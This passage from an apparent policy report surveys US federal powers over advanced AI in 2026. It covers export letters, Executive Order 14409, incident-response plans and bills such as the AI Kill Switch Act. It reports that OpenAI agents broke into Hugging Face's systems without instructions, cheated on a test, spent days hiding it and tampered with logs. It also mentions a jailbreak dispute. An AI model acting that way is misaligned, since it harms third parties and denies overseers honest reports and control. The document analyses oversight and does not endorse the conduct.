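The two sides disagreed about those facts. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way to get around the model's safeguards. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said that the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that the government acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known of them before the release, and that other public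 models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

Outsiders could not check either account without the test results. Two things made the government's technical explanation harder to accept, though neither shows that the jailbreak was harmless. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter as proof that the Pentagon had been right to remove Anthropic.

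Both sides signaled within days that they wanted a quick settlement, and Anthropic later restored access. By November 2026 it had released a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, to the public. No court is known to have ruled on the letter.

### Voluntary review and the charge of licensing

On June 2, ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets up a government review of advanced models before release. Developers take part voluntarily, and the order states that it creates no licensing requirement, but critics call the process licensing in practice.

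Their argument depends on what else the government can do to a company that declines. The government awards large contracts and has shown that it will blacklist a supplier. Since June 12, developers have also known that Commerce can force a released model offline within hours, by private letter and without published standards. Companies therefore have good reason to seek approval first, even if no law requires it.

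The administration answers that the order leaves the decision to release with the developer. The order praises the administration for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on AI companies. Sacks described the June letter as a reluctant last resort against one company over one flaw, which fits this position.

The administration is right on the law, because it claims no licensing power in the order. But the June letter gives companies reason to doubt that, in practice, they could skip the review and release a model without consequences. The letter does not show that Commerce would act against a company merely for declining the review.

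According to Just Security, unless the government accepts broader safety rules for AI, it may be left with only one-off private directives like these letters, which leave other developers guessing what the threat was and how to avoid the same treatment.

### Expiry, renewal and the bills in Congress

The powers that the two administrations used or threatened to use differ in what they can make a company do.

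| Power | What it can compel | Who can be reached | Tested in court on AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 705 of the Act | Reports, records, inspections and sworn testimony. It cannot stop a model's training or release. | Anyone holding information the government needs to administer the Act, including developers and owners of computing clusters | No. Biden's order ended without a known lawsuit. |
| Title I of the Act | Priority for government orders. Whether it can also remove contract limits or force retraining is disputed. | Any company the president finds capable of doing the work | No. The Pentagon threatened to use it but issued no order. |
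| Export controls | A license before controlled technology goes abroad or to a foreign national. In June 2026 this stopped all public use of two models. | Companies that export controlled technology or share it with foreign users or staff | No known ruling. Whether remote use is an export remains open. |

The stopgap funding law extended Section 705 and the main powers of Title I from September 30 to December 11, 2026, in a one-sentence amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2026). The Senate passed that law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, GovCon Wire reports. No later extension is known to have passed. If the Act lapses again, the government will lose these powers until Congress revives them, but it will keep its export controls, because the 2018 law has no expiry date.

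The pending House bill to modernize the Act would extend it by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also limit priority ratings, so a president who wanted to act on a threat like Hegseth's by using a rated contract against an AI developer would have to tie the contract to a declared emergency or disaster.

None of these laws gives the government express power to block a dangerous model. Amodei called for such a power in an essay published days before the June letter, provided that outside experts assessed the risk and companies were protected against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set the standards and the procedure.

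Three proposals in Congress would do this in different ways. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) reports that all three would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for testing and let the government block dangerous models. They would leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the closest to a conventional licensing system, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Rep. Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so companies might still have trouble predicting which models the regulator would block. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would intervene most in companies' operations. It would station government evaluators inside them, make developers liable for unintended harm their models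 cause to third parties, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, so even if Congress passed it early in 2027, the government would still rely largely on its existing powers in the first half of 2028.

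## Federal plans for responding to AI incidents

Powers to question a company or stop a model are of little use in an emergency unless officials learn of the problem in time and know what to do next. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, includes a short section on preparing for AI incidents. The plan does not define the term, but its stated concern is that AI systems might fail and disrupt critical services or infrastructure. More broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system, or a person using one, causes serious harm or comes close to it.

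Some incidents are attacks on an AI system, such as copying a model's weights or planting false examples in its training data so that it learns the wrong thing. Others are attacks carried out with AI. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, told a Senate subcommittee on September 30, 2026, about an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). He said an AI system directed the attacker toward the control network and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default credentials.

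Loss of control, which can happen without an attacker, means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot readily stop it. The same event can also belong to two categories. If a developer's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into another company's systems without instructions, the developer would have lost control of its agents and the other company would be dealing with a hack.

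### CISA's exercises and first AI playbook

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), is the lead civilian agency for cyber defense. Since 2021 it has published incident response playbooks for federal agencies, which set out in advance who does what. Staff confirm and report the incident, isolate the affected machines, remove the intruder, restore service and review what happened. The main benefit of these playbooks is speed, because nobody has to work out whom to call while an attack is spreading.

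CISA began to adapt this approach to AI in 2024 with two tabletop exercises, in which officials and company staff talked through an imagined incident. It used the lessons to write a playbook for the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its forum for working with companies. CISA released the playbook on January 14, 2025, six days before President Biden left office (CISA, 2025). The playbook guides companies and agencies on sharing information about threats to AI systems.

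The playbook is voluntary, and CISA said the procedures can help "if adopted". It is also about cybersecurity, so little of it would probably apply if a model deceived its developer's staff without breaching anyone's systems.

### What the Action Plan called for

The *2025 AI Action Plan* (text in AGORA, 2025) keeps the emphasis on cybersecurity. It calls for the government to build AI into "existing incident response doctrine" rather than write a separate doctrine.

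Its most prominent proposal is an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). In a typical center, companies in one industry, such as banking or health care, report the attacks they see, and analysts pass warnings to the other members, often without naming the victim. DHS would lead the AI-ISAC, working with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The AI-ISAC would be the first such center built around a technology instead of an industry.

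In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said that a draft memo on setting up the AI-ISAC was "working its way through" the agencies and that there was no timeline, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Officials were still considering several options. Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) quotes Andersen describing an "ongoing policy dialogue". CISA does not appear to have announced the center's opening since then, so it was probably still not operating in early December.

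The plan's other proposals are less visible but closer to the practical work of responding:

- NIST and CAISI would work with industry to include AI in the standards, response frameworks and equipment of incident response teams. The plan mentions "fly-away kits", the portable hardware and software that a team takes to a victim's site.
- CISA would revise its playbooks for federal agencies to cover AI systems. An agency's chief information security officer would have to consult its chief AI officer, its senior privacy official and CAISI.
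- DHS would issue guidance to companies on fixing and responding to weaknesses specific to AI.
- Agencies would pass on what they know about AI vulnerabilities to companies, through existing channels where possible.

It is unclear how far agencies have carried out these four proposals. When the plan came out, Cybersecurity Dive questioned whether they could, since CISA had laid off staff and NIST was losing AI and cybersecurity researchers. Seven months later, the outlet reported that CISA was still trying to refill its "depleted ranks."

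PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that a White House office recently asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. The article calls CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently a new name for the same body. The plan would make the center a technical adviser to agencies in an emergency. Its advice would carry less weight if companies suspected that the White House was shaping it, particularly after the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

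The plan also proposes elsewhere that the Pentagon negotiate agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. The Defense Production Act's priorities power could already put the government's orders first, but these agreements would settle the details before a crisis.

### The clearinghouse ordered in June 2026

While the AI-ISAC was still under discussion, the administration created a separate AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form it with the National Security Agency, CISA and the National Cyber Director. Companies take part voluntarily.

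The clearinghouse exists because advanced models can find software flaws faster than people can fix them. Several organizations may scan the same program and report the same flaw, while a more dangerous flaw goes unfixed. The order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

In July the White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities. Treasury manages it. The participants include developers of open-source models, although National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross would not name them, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). Outside experts in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major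 challenges* (2026) called the government's promises overblown but thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle overlaps with the proposed AI-ISAC but does not replace it. Gold Eagle aims to get software flaws fixed, including those that AI has found in non-AI programs. The AI-ISAC would share warnings about threats to AI security more generally, such as a new way to corrupt a model's training data. The order does not mention the AI-ISAC or say how the two would divide the work. Neither is clearly responsible for cases where a developer loses control of its own model.

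### The law that protects companies when they share

All of these arrangements depend on companies volunteering information that could embarrass them or get them sued. A developer that sees someone using its model to break into banks may need to disclose customer data to report it, and rivals that share information may worry about antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces these risks by protecting companies from lawsuits when they follow its rules for sharing technical details of cyber threats with the government or one another. Those rules include removing unneeded personal information.

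The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that the administration's approach to AI security relies heavily on this law. It cites an attack in which people supervised the AI only at a strategic level. Anthropic detected the attack through its own monitoring, so the government had no obvious way to learn of it early unless the company shared what it knew.

Congress has kept the cyber threat-sharing law in force through short extensions, to January 30, 2026, and then to September 30. The current stopgap protects companies until December 11, when most of the Defense Production Act also expires. *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in November that banks, utilities and other industries wanted protection through 2035. As of December 5, Congress does not appear to have passed a longer extension. If the law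 lapses, companies can still share information, but their lawyers will have more reason to advise against it.

Infrastructure companies have already lost a second protection. DHS used to hold confidential meetings with them through a council whose rules protected participants from some legal risks. Its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, does not offer that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

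Even a permanent version of the 2015 law would not cover every warning about loss of control, because the law is limited to threats to the security of information systems. A warning that a model had broken into another company's systems would probably qualify, but a warning that a model had learned to deceive its developers might not, unless the deception also put a system's security at risk.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

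In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, testified that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their cybersecurity skills, and that roughly 700 took part in the breach. He said the agents had also found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide it.

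The public learned of the breach from OpenAI. It is unclear whether any federal agency heard earlier, but Congress was still asking for basic facts two months later. On September 10, Sen. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation. The same day, Sen. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they needed to assess its models. OpenAI answered that it had already investigated and published a detailed report (Freking 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to Hawley's hearing on September 30.

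No general federal law seems to have required OpenAI to tell the government. In February CISA was still preparing a regulation that would make critical infrastructure companies report serious cyber incidents. Congress designed that duty for the victims of attacks, so it would not naturally apply to a developer whose model attacked someone else. The president could have demanded the facts under section 705, but only after learning of the incident. Sen. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, said at the hearing that many similar incidents might never become public.

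The federal government's power to order a halt was just as uncertain. OpenAI could stop its own agents, and Hugging Face could try to shut them out. The closest federal precedent was the export letter of June 12, but it was aimed only at foreign nationals, so a similar order might not have stopped American engineers from running a test inside their own company.

Criminal law may also be hard to apply to AI incidents. Executive Order 14409 directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators that criminal statutes traditionally require proof of human intent, which is hard to find when AI agents act on their own. He urged Congress to consider strict liability, which would make developers pay without proof of fault when agents cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure. A nonprofit,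 Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law, seeking a court order to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

### Private talks and a new task force

The administration's first known response was to negotiate privately. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in early August that officials and companies were working on undisclosed safety measures and that lawmakers were criticizing the strategy as "ad-hoc". The talks seem to have been connected to the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409, which lets developers give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The White House finalized the rules for this review in August but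 had not published them by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of tests could help a developer prepare a model to pass them, and a description of a weakness could help an attacker. But these reasons do not justify keeping the basic procedure secret, and hospitals, utilities and smaller AI companies cannot plan around duties and contact points they have never seen. The review also may not fit what happened at OpenAI, because the order requires officials to measure cyber abilities and concentrates on models approaching release, while the Hugging Face breach happened during a test.

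On October 4 President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. He chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026) noted that CISA was not part of the project, although it runs the playbooks and has the closest working relationships with infrastructure companies.

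When the task force started work in mid-October, it nonetheless told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). This is the closest the government has come to requiring companies to report loss of control. But no statute appears to support the demand, so compliance probably depends on companies wanting to keep federal contracts and avoid harsher measures. The task force's 120 days run into February 2027.

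Some members of Congress want firmer rules. Rep. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, sought to add language on containing models to the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). The revised bill has no binding federal standards, which suggests that he did not get a mandatory containment rule. In October, Sens. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration to ask for federal safety standards and independent testing. They also wanted agencies to test whether models can escape the restricted environments in which developers run them (CyberScoop, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

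### A separate plan for loss of control

Reps. Ted Lieu (D-CA) and Nathaniel Moran (R-TX) introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, the bill closest to a dedicated response plan, in July after the breach. According to The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or shut down a model, report incidents and preserve forensic records. It would also let the Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, order the shutdown of a system judged capable of "catastrophic harm".

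The argument for such a plan is that ordinary cyber procedures are designed for an outside attacker and a victim who wants help. In a loss-of-control incident, the developer holds most of the evidence, may be liable for the damage, and may lose money by stopping the model. The evidence may also be unreliable. Painter testified that OpenAI's agents had tried to interfere with logs, which investigators would normally use to reconstruct events. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, told senators that recent incidents were "warning shots" and that researchers had no reliable way to monitor a model whose reasoning people could not read. He recommended independent evaluations and stronger monitoring throughout development, which would help responders detect a problem but would not settle who was in charge.

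Others would build on existing arrangements. IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for sharing information through existing centers, though IT-ISAC is one of them and stands to benefit. Gaudette asked Congress to update the information-sharing laws and give infrastructure operators a clearer federal contact during attacks. He said that many small and midsize utilities lacked the staff and money to monitor their networks properly. A second set of procedures for AI incidents could make matters worse for them, since a utility under attack may not know whether a criminal or a runaway agent is responsible, and the first steps are much the same. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, objects more broadly that self-serving hype about AI "going rogue" is steering regulators toward the wrong fixes.

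The case for relying on existing procedures is convincing when applied to victims. Hugging Face needed to find the intruders, lock them out and repair its systems, whether the intruders were people or AI systems. The case is much weaker for AI developers, because no existing playbook requires them to report a loss of control, preserve the evidence or stop the model. Congress could add those duties to CISA's procedures without creating a separate response organization.

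The shutdown power needs more caution. A test based on a system's capabilities could let officials shut down models that have caused no harm, and those officials would belong to an administration that has already punished one AI company over a contract dispute. A shutdown order would also do little about a model whose weights had been published or stolen, because the developer could not switch off copies on other people's machines.
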